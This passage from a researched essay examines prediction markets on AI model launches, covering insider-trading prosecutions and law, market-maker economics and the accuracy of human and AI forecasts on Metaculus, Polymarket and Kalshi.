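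According to Dubach, the same account had made more than $150,000 by correctly predicting when Google would launch its model Gemini 3.0 in November 2025. This claim comes from blockchain observers, while the sums that prosecutors gave in May concern Year in Search.

It is less clear how tightly Google restricted access to the search results. An FBI official said that Spagnuolo had abused "elevated access", while a Google spokesperson told CBS News that he had used a tool available to all employees. The spokesperson still called the bets a serious breach of company policy, and Google put Spagnuolo on leave.

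Spagnuolo did not enter a plea at his first court appearance, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026). In September his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges. They did not outright deny that he had made money from Google's internal information, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), which again quotes WIRED. They argued that the bets fell outside American commodities law, that the United States had no authority over an Italian citizen betting from Zurich on a foreign platform, and that the information had no commercial value to Google.

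### When is it illegal to trade on a secret?

The relevant rule is the CFTC's Rule 180.1, which the agency modelled on the rule against insider trading in shares. Dubach explains that a trader violates Rule 180.1 only if he breached an existing duty, usually a promise to keep the information confidential. Knowing more than the other side isn't an offence. A farmer who trades grain futures may use what he knows about his own crop, and commodity markets exist partly to collect such knowledge.

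An OpenAI engineer who has signed a confidentiality agreement, learns the launch date and buys YES is close to the standard case of insider trading. Someone who bought YES after hearing Microsoft's Andreas Braun announce publicly that GPT-4 was imminent had made no promise of confidentiality. The same is true of a programmer who spots an unreleased model's name in a tool that anyone can download. A business customer who tests a model under a non-disclosure agreement is probably in the engineer's position, because such an agreement can create the same duty.

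In March 2026 the CFTC's enforcement director called it a "myth" that the law allows insider trading on prediction markets, according to Debevoise's *Polymarket Insider Trading Charges Illustrate DOJ and CFTC Prediction Markets Enforcement Strategy* (2026). The first court decision on the question came in the case of Gannon Van Dyke, an American soldier. Prosecutors accuse him of making more than $400,000 on Polymarket by trading on classified knowledge of the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. He has pleaded not guilty.

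Van Dyke argued that judges could not simply extend insider-trading doctrine from shares to commodities. The court rejected this argument on 26 October 2026 because the commodities provisions copy the wording of the securities ones. The ruling lets the case go to trial but does not decide what Van Dyke did (Legal 500, *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed*, 2026). On 1 December the judge was still considering what evidence Van Dyke could present (Brush, *Judge In Maduro Raid Case Mulls If Other Wagers Relevant*, 2026).

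The largest open question is whether these contracts are "swaps", the category of financial instrument that the commodities charges depend on. Under the statute, a swap must depend on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". The government argued that owners of Venezuelan debt could have used the Maduro contracts as insurance. According to Steptoe's *Are Geopolitical Event Contracts "Swaps"?* (2026), the judge treated this as a question of fact for the trial.

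Two weeks later, another judge of the same court decided that sports contracts are not swaps. She denied a request by the exchange Novig to stop New York from applying its gambling laws, according to The Block's *New York federal judge denies Novig's injunction bid* (2026). Courts elsewhere disagree about how far states can regulate the exchanges. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *SDNY Rejects Bid To Block States From Regulating Prediction Markets* lists one federal appeals court on each side, and several courts have avoided deciding whether the contracts are swaps.

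A contract on the release of GPT-6 should be easier to classify as a swap than one on a basketball game or a celebrity's search ranking, because a new model can take customers from other software companies, and one of those companies might buy the contract as insurance. Contracts on whether a model can beat a grandmaster look much more like sports contracts.

Wire fraud carries a longer maximum sentence than commodities fraud and doesn't depend on the definition of a swap, but it does require that the secret was someone's property. A 2025 appeals decision held that a company's confidential information qualifies as property only if it has commercial value to the company, which is why Spagnuolo's lawyers say the search results had none. According to the National Law Review, the complaints against him allege that controlling the timing of the list's release was worth money because Google uses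 the release in a marketing campaign that draws users and advertisers.

A developer could probably make that argument more easily about a model, because developers choose launch dates with competitors in mind. OpenAI also cited competition when it withheld GPT-4's size, which would help a prosecutor show that a leaked parameter count had value.

Jurisdiction is another problem. Polymarket's main exchange has been closed to Americans, and a company registered in Panama formally runs it. The CFTC alleges that the business operates from New York, where employees decided which contracts to list. If courts don't accept this, American law might not reach an engineer in London or Zurich who breaks the same promise as a colleague in San Francisco. According to the National Law Review, the complaints also leave unclear whether a confidentiality policy is enough by itself to create liability, and whether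 the government must prove that a trader knew he was misusing a secret.

### What exchanges and employers forbid

An employer can dismiss someone for breaking its own rules, so OpenAI didn't need to wait for the courts. A spokesperson told WIRED that the company's policies prohibit staff from using confidential information for personal gain, "including in prediction markets". The Information reported in December 2025 that more companies were extending their share-trading rules to cover prediction markets.

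In September 2026 the National Law Review listed product-release dates among the information that employees might try to profit from. It advised companies to mention betting platforms explicitly in their policies and to keep records of who looks up sensitive data. In cases like those that Unusual Whales flagged, a company could compare these records with a wallet's betting history to see who had opened the launch plan just before a bet.

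Polymarket's position on insider trading has changed. In 2025 its chief executive, Shayne Coplan, said it was "cool" that the exchange "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market". Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* quotes this and his remark that it is good for people to have an edge. When Dubach wrote, before the first American charges, Polymarket's terms of service did not specifically mention insider trading. By May 2026 the company was telling CBS News that it prohibited the practice, had flagged the trader in the Google case and had worked with the authorities. The Korean newspaper 머니투데이's *'구글 최다 검색인물?'...내부 정보로 베팅, 18억 번 직원의 최후* (2026) reports that Polymarket is also developing a detection tool with Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency.

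Kalshi verifies its customers' identities, so it can look for insiders more directly. ABC News reported that its staff compare customers' names with employment records, social media and lists of campaign workers. Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and says it passed that number in the first three months of 2026. A video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast was among the first people it publicly banned. Comparing names could match a customer who bets on Claude with a public profile that lists Anthropic as an employer, but it would miss a friend or relative betting on the employee's behalf.

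Insiders have little to gain personally on a play-money market such as Manifold, where the currency, mana, can't be cashed out. The Manifold employee who met the GPT-4 traders was glad that people with privileged information could "safely contribute to public forecasts". But an employee who bets mana on a secret launch date still reveals something about it, so an employer that cares about secrecy has the same reason to object as it would to a real-money bet.

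### The case for letting insiders trade

If a market is meant to inform the public about what will happen, excluding the people who know seems perverse. Suppose a launch contract trades at 20 cents, and an employee who knows that the model is ready buys until the price reaches 60. Everyone who looks at the price now has a better forecast, including a small company that is deciding whether to build on the old model and has no contacts at the laboratory or subscription to a well-sourced newsletter.

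Secrets also leak without markets, for example to journalists and friends. A trade on a public blockchain at least leaves a record that investigators can follow later, and other traders can react to it immediately. According to Dubach, programmers have built bots that copy suspected insiders, and one bot reportedly turned $5,700 into $80,000 during the Maduro raid. Copying moves the price further than the insider's own money would, which spreads the information faster.

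Stephanie (2026), in *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*, reports a related argument from Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, that transparent trading helps expose insiders. This argument supports markets where investigators can see the trades, and such markets can still ban insiders.

Insiders profit by buying while the price is still wrong, so they have an incentive to move it slowly and to wait until the plan is firm. This weakens the argument that insider trading is useful because it makes prices more accurate. The 13 wallets that bet on OpenAI's browser appeared in the last 40 hours before the launch. Even if all of them belonged to insiders, the public gained less than two days' notice of a launch OpenAI was about to announce anyway.

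Inside knowledge would be more useful on questions that a developer may never answer, such as how large a model is or whether the developer abandoned a training run. But the reward for trading on these questions is smallest, because the market may end in a refund or pay only if the press finds out.

### What insiders cost everyone else

An insider's profit comes from other traders. One of the Polymarket contracts on Gemini 3.0's launch had 3,192 traders, according to Struct. If AlphaRaccoon's reported $150,000 had all come from them, each would have lost about $47 on average. Most people could afford that, but insider trading is a bigger problem for market makers, who always stand ready to trade.

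Suppose a trader offers to buy a contract at 48 cents and to sell it at 52. She has no opinion about the launch and values the contract at 50. Her customers buy and sell in equal numbers, and she makes 2 cents on each trade on average. Now suppose that one customer in ten is an employee who knows that the launch will meet the deadline. He buys from her at 52 cents, the contract pays $1, and she loses 48 cents. Over ten trades she makes

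9 × 2 − 48 = −30 cents,

so a steady small profit has become a loss of 3 cents a trade. She can't refuse to deal with him, because he looks like any other customer.

What she can do is charge everyone more. Let λ be the share of informed customers and *s* the distance in dollars between each of her prices and 50 cents. She breaks even when her gains from the others cover her losses to the insiders:

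(1 − λ) × *s* = λ × (0.50 − *s*), which gives *s* = λ / 2.

If one customer in ten is informed, *s* is 5 cents, so she has to buy at 45 cents and sell at 55. She would break even at her original prices if one customer in 25 were informed.

The wider gap then drives away ordinary customers but not the employee. Somebody who puts the chance of a launch at 54% would have bought at 52 cents but won't at 55. The employee, who knows that the contract is worth a dollar, still buys. If three of the nine ordinary customers leave, the informed share of traders rises to one in seven, and the market maker has to move her prices to about 43 and 57. That drives away more customers, and the gap widens again. At 43 and 57, the gap is also wide enough for Polymarket to display the price of the last trade, which may be old.

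Dubach compares this to the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, in which buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones pay less for all of them, so the owners of good cars stop selling. He also cites the Dartmouth economist Eric Zitzewitz, who argues that prediction markets need many uninformed traders to function. On this view, insiders make the price more accurate on the day they trade but make the market worse at predicting everything they don't know about.

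How serious this is depends on λ, which nobody has measured. Unusual Whales flagged only 77 positions in almost three years, very few compared with the thousands of people who traded a single Gemini contract. But insiders probably make larger bets than average, and the searches will have missed some. The share must also vary over time. Months before a launch there may be no firm date to know, so the trader in the example has little to fear from insiders. In the final days she may prefer to withdraw her offers.

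Employers have a separate objection. Matt Levine, a financial columnist whom Dubach discusses, argues that insider trading is wrong because it resembles theft, not because it is unfair. The employee uses the company's information without its permission. If OpenAI allowed its staff to bet, this objection would disappear, but the trader offering 48 and 52 would lose just as much.

A developer has good reason to forbid its employees from trading on its secrets, because their bets could reveal its plans. The judge in the Van Dyke case cited published reports that foreign governments study prediction markets for signs of American military plans. A competitor could likewise watch bets on Claude or GPT and bring forward its own launch, which may cost the developer far more than the $3,000 an engineer might make from the secret.

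For release dates, the case against insider trading is stronger than the case for it. Insider trades let the public learn the date slightly sooner, but the risk of trading against an employee discourages other people from making the early forecasts that would be most useful.

### Staff who can change the answer

An employee who only knows the launch date can at most make the price accurate before the date is announced, but one who can change the date can bet first and then make the bet come true. The price then contains no information about the company's original plan, and everyone on the other side loses for a reason that no research could have revealed.

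Polymarket's release contracts end at 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time, so an engineer could decide the result by reporting a fault that evening and asking for one more day of tests. On 23 April 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, a NO contract for that date cost about 7 cents. Someone able to delay the launch past midnight could in principle have turned $700 into $10,000, but there were probably too few contracts for sale at that price, which limits what a saboteur can earn.

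The person who writes the announcement can profit even more easily, because under Polymarket's later Mythos rules, the words "Mythos-class" in a blog post can make a contract pay a dollar. An engineer who worked on GPT-5 could also buy contracts in Mira's Manifold market on the model's size and then settle it by revealing the number. The market would resolve correctly if he told the truth.

In the cases above, nobody has publicly alleged that someone at an AI company moved a launch or changed its wording for a bet. Unusual Whales flagged people who seemed to know a date in advance, and prosecutors accuse Spagnuolo of reading a list, not of altering it. OpenAI has not disclosed what its former employee traded.

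There are closer parallels in politics. Kalshi suspended three congressional candidates for betting on their own races, according to ABC News. In June 2026 Fortune published a report that federal investigators were looking into whether George Santos, a former congressman, had illegally bet on Kalshi against his own actions. Investigators in that case could start from a well-known person and a public act. But a one-day delay to a model launch looks like any other software delay, and the company may never explain it.

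## How accurate have forecasts about AI been?

People usually grade forecasters by taking many of their probabilities and measuring how far each was from what happened. The Brier score does this for yes-or-no questions. If a forecaster gives *n* probabilities *pᵢ*, and each outcome *oᵢ* is 1 for YES and 0 for NO, the score is the mean squared gap between them:

(1/*n*) × Σ (*pᵢ* − *oᵢ*)².

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens. Three of the release prices given earlier can serve as an example.

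| Contract | Price | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 before 2025 | 7% | NO | 0.005 |
| GPT-5 by 10 August 2025 | 75% | YES | 0.063 |
| GPT-5.6 by 30 June 2026 | 74% | NO | 0.548 |

The average is 0.205, only a little better than answering 50% three times. Nearly nine tenths of the total comes from the GPT-5.6 contract, because squaring the errors gives confident mistakes more weight. If traders had priced that contract at 50%, the average would have been 0.106.

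Forecasts are calibrated if things given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability. Three questions are far too few to check this. Calibration also isn't enough to make a forecaster useful. *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors* (Grilo, 2023) found that 34% of Metaculus's yes-or-no questions had ended in YES. Someone who answered 34% to every question would have been perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about the individual questions, and would have had a Brier score of 0.34 × 0.66 = 0.224.

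### Two comparisons from 2023

Grilo wanted to know whether Metaculus beat a rule that needs no knowledge of the subject. For each question, the rule looks at the questions in the same categories that had already resolved, and gives the probability

(1 + number that resolved YES) / (2 + number that resolved).

If 6 of 18 earlier questions resolved YES, the rule gives 7/20, or 35%. The scores below are averages over the whole time each question was open.

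| Forecast | AI questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weighted by users' track records | 0.160 | 0.122 |
| Metaculus, community median | 0.210 | 0.127 |
| Rule based on past questions | 0.248 | 0.247 |

On AI questions, the weighted forecast's error was 0.160, 35% lower than the rule's. People often quote that figure, but a reader who relied on the community median would have had an error of 0.210, only 15% lower than the rule's. On all subjects together, the median's error was 49% lower, so either AI questions were harder or Metaculus's users were worse at them.

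The comparison is slightly inexact. Metaculus's scores cover 64 AI questions, but the rule's cover only 56 because Grilo left out questions that belonged to groups. The rule is also a weak benchmark. Forecasting 34% on every question would have scored better across all subjects, although nobody could have known that figure in advance.

Metaculus published its own analysis after someone called its AI forecasts "near chance". It also used 64 questions and found a score of 0.207 for the median forecast and 0.182 for the weighted forecast. It used a slightly different list of AI categories, which may explain the difference from Grilo's 0.160. Its staff then simulated a perfectly calibrated median, which still scored worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time by chance. This is a fair defence against the charge of miscalibration, but it also means that 64 questions can't show that the forecasts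 were well calibrated.

Metaculus did better on 88 questions that asked for a number or a date. It graded these by averaging the Brier score over every possible threshold. The median forecast scored 0.096, against 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range. That baseline is easy to beat, because ruling out part of a wide range is enough.

Nikos Bosse's *Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets* compares the two sites on 64 questions that a bot had copied from Metaculus to Manifold, scoring both over the same days. Metaculus had an average score of 0.084 and Manifold 0.107 (lower is better), and Metaculus scored better on 48 of the questions.

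These questions weren't about AI. The person running the bot chose whatever interested him, including many questions on the war in Ukraine, and forecasts about one war tend to be right or wrong together. Bosse disclosed that he worked for Metaculus. The copied markets also had far fewer participants than the originals, and one commenter guessed that some never got ten trades and were obviously mispriced. The result may therefore mostly reflect neglected markets, and it is poor evidence about a Manifold market with 2,000 traders, like the one on chess.

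### Newer scores from the exchanges

There is now a great deal of data on Polymarket and Kalshi, but the main studies were not designed to grade AI questions. *Empirical calibration of Polymarket*, an analysis of 7,661 markets from April 2026, reports the most favorable figure, a Brier score of 0.025 for prices a day before resolution. The score for prices thirty days before resolution was 0.042.

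Easy questions improve a site's average score, so Polymarket's 0.025 and Metaculus's 0.210 don't show that Polymarket is eight times better. Suppose a date ladder has twelve early deadlines, each at 3%, and all of them pass without a launch. The thirteenth contract is at 50%. The average score for the ladder is 0.020, even though the traders did no better than a coin flip on the one deadline that was in doubt. The analysis includes a warning against comparing sites whose questions differ in difficulty.

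A skill score partly corrects for this by measuring how much of a simple baseline's error the forecasts remove. *The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis on 188,509 Polymarket markets, reports a score of 40% overall, 26% for sport and 57% for politics. The thesis also accounts for the dependence between contracts on the same event. For example, the five deadlines for GPT-6 Astra all depended on one launch, so they shouldn't count as five separate tests of the traders' skill.

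Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket to estimate how far prices should be stretched or shrunk. Leaving aside a general tilt towards YES or NO, the method is

true odds = (odds implied by the price)^*b*.

Prices are right on average if *b* is 1 and too close to 50% if it is above 1. On Kalshi, *b* averaged 0.99 in the last hour before resolution and 1.32 more than a month before. A price of 70 cents implies odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. With a *b* of 1.32, the corrected odds are 2.33 raised to the power 1.32, or 3.06, which is a probability of 75%.

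The right correction for a contract on the next GPT is unknown. Among contracts more than a month from resolution, *b* was 1.73 for politics, which turns 70 cents into 81%, and 0.96 for entertainment, which turns it into 69%. Le put Polymarket's contracts on technology launches in a category called "Other", which held 42.5% of the site's markets, and did not score that category. Applying the average correction to such contracts can make a forecast less accurate. It would have cut the chance of a Claude Mythos release by June 2026 from 11% to 6%, shortly before Anthropic released a Mythos-class model.

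Trading volume may matter more than subject. In the 2024 American election, Kalshi and Polymarket beat the poll-based models in every battleground state, according to *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026). But Kalshi's markets on single House districts, which ran for only six days with little trading, were less accurate. The result for the big races is also disputed. Vanderbilt researchers who examined the last five weeks of the campaign doubted that the markets priced it efficiently, according to DL News, while a Kalshi spokesman said their method "completely misunderstands prediction markets". An AI contract with a few hundred dollars of trading a day is more like the House district markets than the presidential ones.

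### Why a price can differ from what traders believe

Some of the error in a market price comes from fees and thin trading rather than from traders' opinions. If fees come to one cent a contract, nobody gains by correcting an error smaller than a cent. On a quiet Manifold market, one user with a large balance can set the price alone, and others may not bother to correct it when they can only win play money.

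For distant questions the biggest problem is usually the lost interest, as with the five-year chess contract at 34 cents. At 5% interest, a certain $1 in two years is worth 1/1.05² = $0.907 today, so a trader who is sure of YES should still refuse to pay more than about 91 cents. More generally, let *D* be today's value of a certain dollar on the resolution date. Someone who believes in a probability *p* buys YES only below *pD* and NO only below (1 − *p*)*D*. She therefore does nothing while the price of YES is between

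*pD* and 1 − (1 − *p*)*D*.

The width of that range is 1 − *D*, or about 9 cents here, whatever she believes. If she puts the chance at 90%, she has no reason to trade at any price from 82 to 91 cents.

Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, looked for this discount on Polymarket. Their best example is a market on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, where NO cost around 96 cents for months, though presumably few traders thought there was a 4% chance of his return. Prices of contracts that looked nearly certain implied that traders wanted a return of roughly 3% to 7% a year for waiting, depending on the method. Correcting for this removed 48% to 88% of the underpricing of long-dated favourites.

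That range may favour the theory too much, because Gebele and Matthes left out markets whose prices later reversed sharply. That exclusion alone will make the remaining favourites look underpriced. The correction also hardly changed the Brier score. For contracts more than 180 days from settlement, it fell from 0.1070 to 0.1063, compared with 0.032 for those within a month. Distant forecasts were worse mainly because the future was uncertain, and paying interest will not reduce that uncertainty.

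The discount also pushes prices towards 50%. At a price of 20 cents, a YES buyer ties up 20 cents and a NO buyer ties up 80. If the price is two cents too low, the YES buyer can expect to earn 10%, but if it is two cents too high, the NO buyer can expect to earn only 2.5%. Errors that make an unlikely event look too likely therefore tend to go uncorrected, which is another reason to distrust the 15% chance that GPT-5 has over 100 trillion parameters.

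Estimates of the size of this bias vary a lot. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) cites a study of the older exchange Intrade that found a bias of 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points. Maresca's own experiment found 0.72 points. In it, language models traded on the same information but were told that the market would resolve in either four days or two years. Paying interest on positions recovered about 83% of the accuracy lost to the longer wait, and raised the share of wealth that the traders invested from 17% to 62%. I would take the direction of these results more seriously than the size, since a language model told to imagine a two-year wait doesn't need the money in the meantime.

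Exchanges have started to compensate traders for waiting. The table combines the terms Kalshi listed in November 2026, those Polymarket listed in March, and Manifold's *New financial system* (2026).

| Site | Interest on open positions | Borrowing to trade |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | 3.50% a year, for American customers with an average balance of at least $250 | Traders pay the full stake |
| Polymarket | 4% a year, on 13 political events and none about AI | Through outside lenders |
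| Manifold | None in the new system | Loans at 0.03% a day |
| Metaculus | Users stake nothing | Not needed |

If savings earn 5% elsewhere, the 3.5% interest Kalshi pays shrinks the two-year discount from about 9 cents to about 3. Polymarket's program did nothing for AI contracts, at least in March. Traders there can borrow from services such as Gondor, which lends against a whole portfolio of positions (The Block, *Gondor v1 to let users borrow against their entire Polymarket portfolio*). In July, Polymarket applied for a US licence that would let it support trading on margin, where customers put up only part of the stake (Castro 2026, *Polymarket Applies for US Margin Trading Licence*, citing Bloomberg). Kalshi's clearing house told regulators in a March letter that its event contracts are not traded on margin (quoted by the software firm Protofire).

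Manifold's loans help only to a limited extent with the questions that take longest to resolve. A rate of 0.03% a day comes to more than 11% a year, and only actively traded markets qualify, which probably excludes the market on 100 trillion parameters because it has just 14 traders. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System*, which criticises the site's earlier loans, argues that lending removes the discount only if traders get the entire cost back at once and repay it when the market resolves. Metaculus avoids this problem, so its forecasts for dates many years away are easier to interpret than market prices.

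### Do forecasts about AI err in one direction?

The Brier score squares each error, so it doesn't show whether traders expected launches too early or too late. Averaging the errors without squaring them does. In the three-question example, the prices were 7 points too high, 25 too low and 74 too high, so traders overestimated the chance of a release by 19 points on average. That fits the common complaint that people always expect the next model too soon.

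But add one more contract, on Astra's release by 15 September 2026, which traders priced at 40% in mid-August. If OpenAI let subscribers in by then, as it had promised, that price was 60 points too low and the average error becomes −1. A lean that disappears when somebody adds one question is not much of a lean. (I picked these contracts for illustration, and a proper test would need every contract at a fixed distance from its deadline.)

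By contrast, panels surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected AI systems to achieve benchmark results later than they did. The panels include experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, who answer questions about future AI progress without trading. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* similarly observes that AI experts, including many safety advocates, have predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters.

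Metaculus lets anyone join and revise a forecast at any time, unlike a one-off survey, and it is not a market. Between August 2025 and July 2026, its date for the first "weakly general AI" moved from April 2027 to August 2028. Some of that delay is expected, because a forecast date should slip somewhat whenever time passes and the event doesn't happen. If people see the same chance of the event in every month to come, their median date moves back by one month per month, which accounts for 11 of the 16 months. The other five reflect a real change of mind, with the forecast wait growing from 20 months to 25. The question is still open, so it is too early to call either date an error.

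Forecasters can expect releases too early and benchmark results too late. A release date depends on the developer's plans, its safety tests and what it decides to call the model. OpenAI took longer than many expected to use the name GPT-5, but it kept releasing better models in the meantime, and those models counted towards benchmark records. The average delay in a release market is therefore a poor basis for adjusting a forecast of what AI will be able to do next year.

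The chess markets show no consistent bias either. Traders were probably too optimistic in January 2025 and, if the later leaderboard is right, too pessimistic about Google's next model in April 2026. I suspect forecasters overreact to the latest model they have seen, but there is little evidence for this.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now make these forecasts too. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares these systems with superforecasters. The institute's software generates some questions from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and takes others from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

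In July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, uses an ensemble of models that search for current information, answer sub-questions and combine their forecasts. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets. Those questions are more interesting here because they often concern one-off events, whereas computers have an obvious advantage on questions where it helps to look up old share prices.

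"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The institute's test did not reject equal accuracy, but that can happen even when accuracy differs if there are too few questions. The institute last collected forecasts from the superforecasters in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. It planned a new round for autumn 2026.

Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains that on market questions, systems in the tournament see the current market forecast. A program that simply repeated the market price would be as accurate as the market. Cassi's result therefore doesn't show how well its system would do on a new contract with no useful price, such as the one on Astra's successor when only one dollar had been traded.

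Other evidence suggests that the best AI systems are close to the best human forecasters. Astral Codex Ten estimated in July that the best AI systems would score about 31 on Metaculus's scale and its professional forecasters 36, and that AI would catch up in about six months. In the spring Metaculus Cup, a tournament of around fifty questions, humans took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third.

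A founder also told Scott Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. This is his own account, and nobody knows how many similar bots lost all their money. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), where language models traded on Kalshi, the highest win rate was 55.2%, mostly on weather contracts. A win rate is hard to interpret without the prices paid, but this one doesn't suggest that an ordinary model can easily make large profits.

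These systems could matter most in thin markets, because they are cheap. FutureSearch, another company, charged Alexander $8 for a forecast that took five minutes and cited 212 sources. If 200 release contracts are on offer at 10 cents below their true value, buying them all earns $20 on average, or $12 after paying for the forecast. Few people would spend an afternoon on research for $12, but a bot can do it hundreds of times a week. The founder with the $2 million said he couldn't repeat his run because his AI had already taken most of the easy profits. If that's true, some of Kalshi's prices must have become more accurate.

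The same calculation is much less encouraging for secrets such as parameter counts. If bets are refunded when the developer doesn't publish the count, and there is a 20% chance that it does, the expected gain falls from $20 to $4, which doesn't cover the $8. The AI also reads the same leaks and price lists as everyone else.

Bots may make some prices look better supported than they are. When Alexander asked two AI systems how likely it was that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040, they answered 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. The agreement is encouraging, but two systems that read the same web pages, and perhaps rely on the same underlying model, could make the same mistake. If a hundred traders all consult them, they add only one or two independent opinions to the price. If the systems look at the price before answering, their forecasts may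 also partly repeat it.

Alexander doesn't always trust these forecasting systems. They gave 1% and 2.2% for a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, a cause his movement is spending money on. He admitted that disagreeing with them looked bad, but he still thought a treaty was more likely than that. He argued that such a strange event is unlike the elections and wars on which people have tested these systems.

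Alexander quotes a more general prediction by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI will never meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think good human forecasters are already nearly as accurate as the unpredictability of these events allows. Alexander expects to find out in the next year or two whether they are right. Forecasts of release dates may have a similar limit, since a developer can change its plans, as OpenAI did with Astra.
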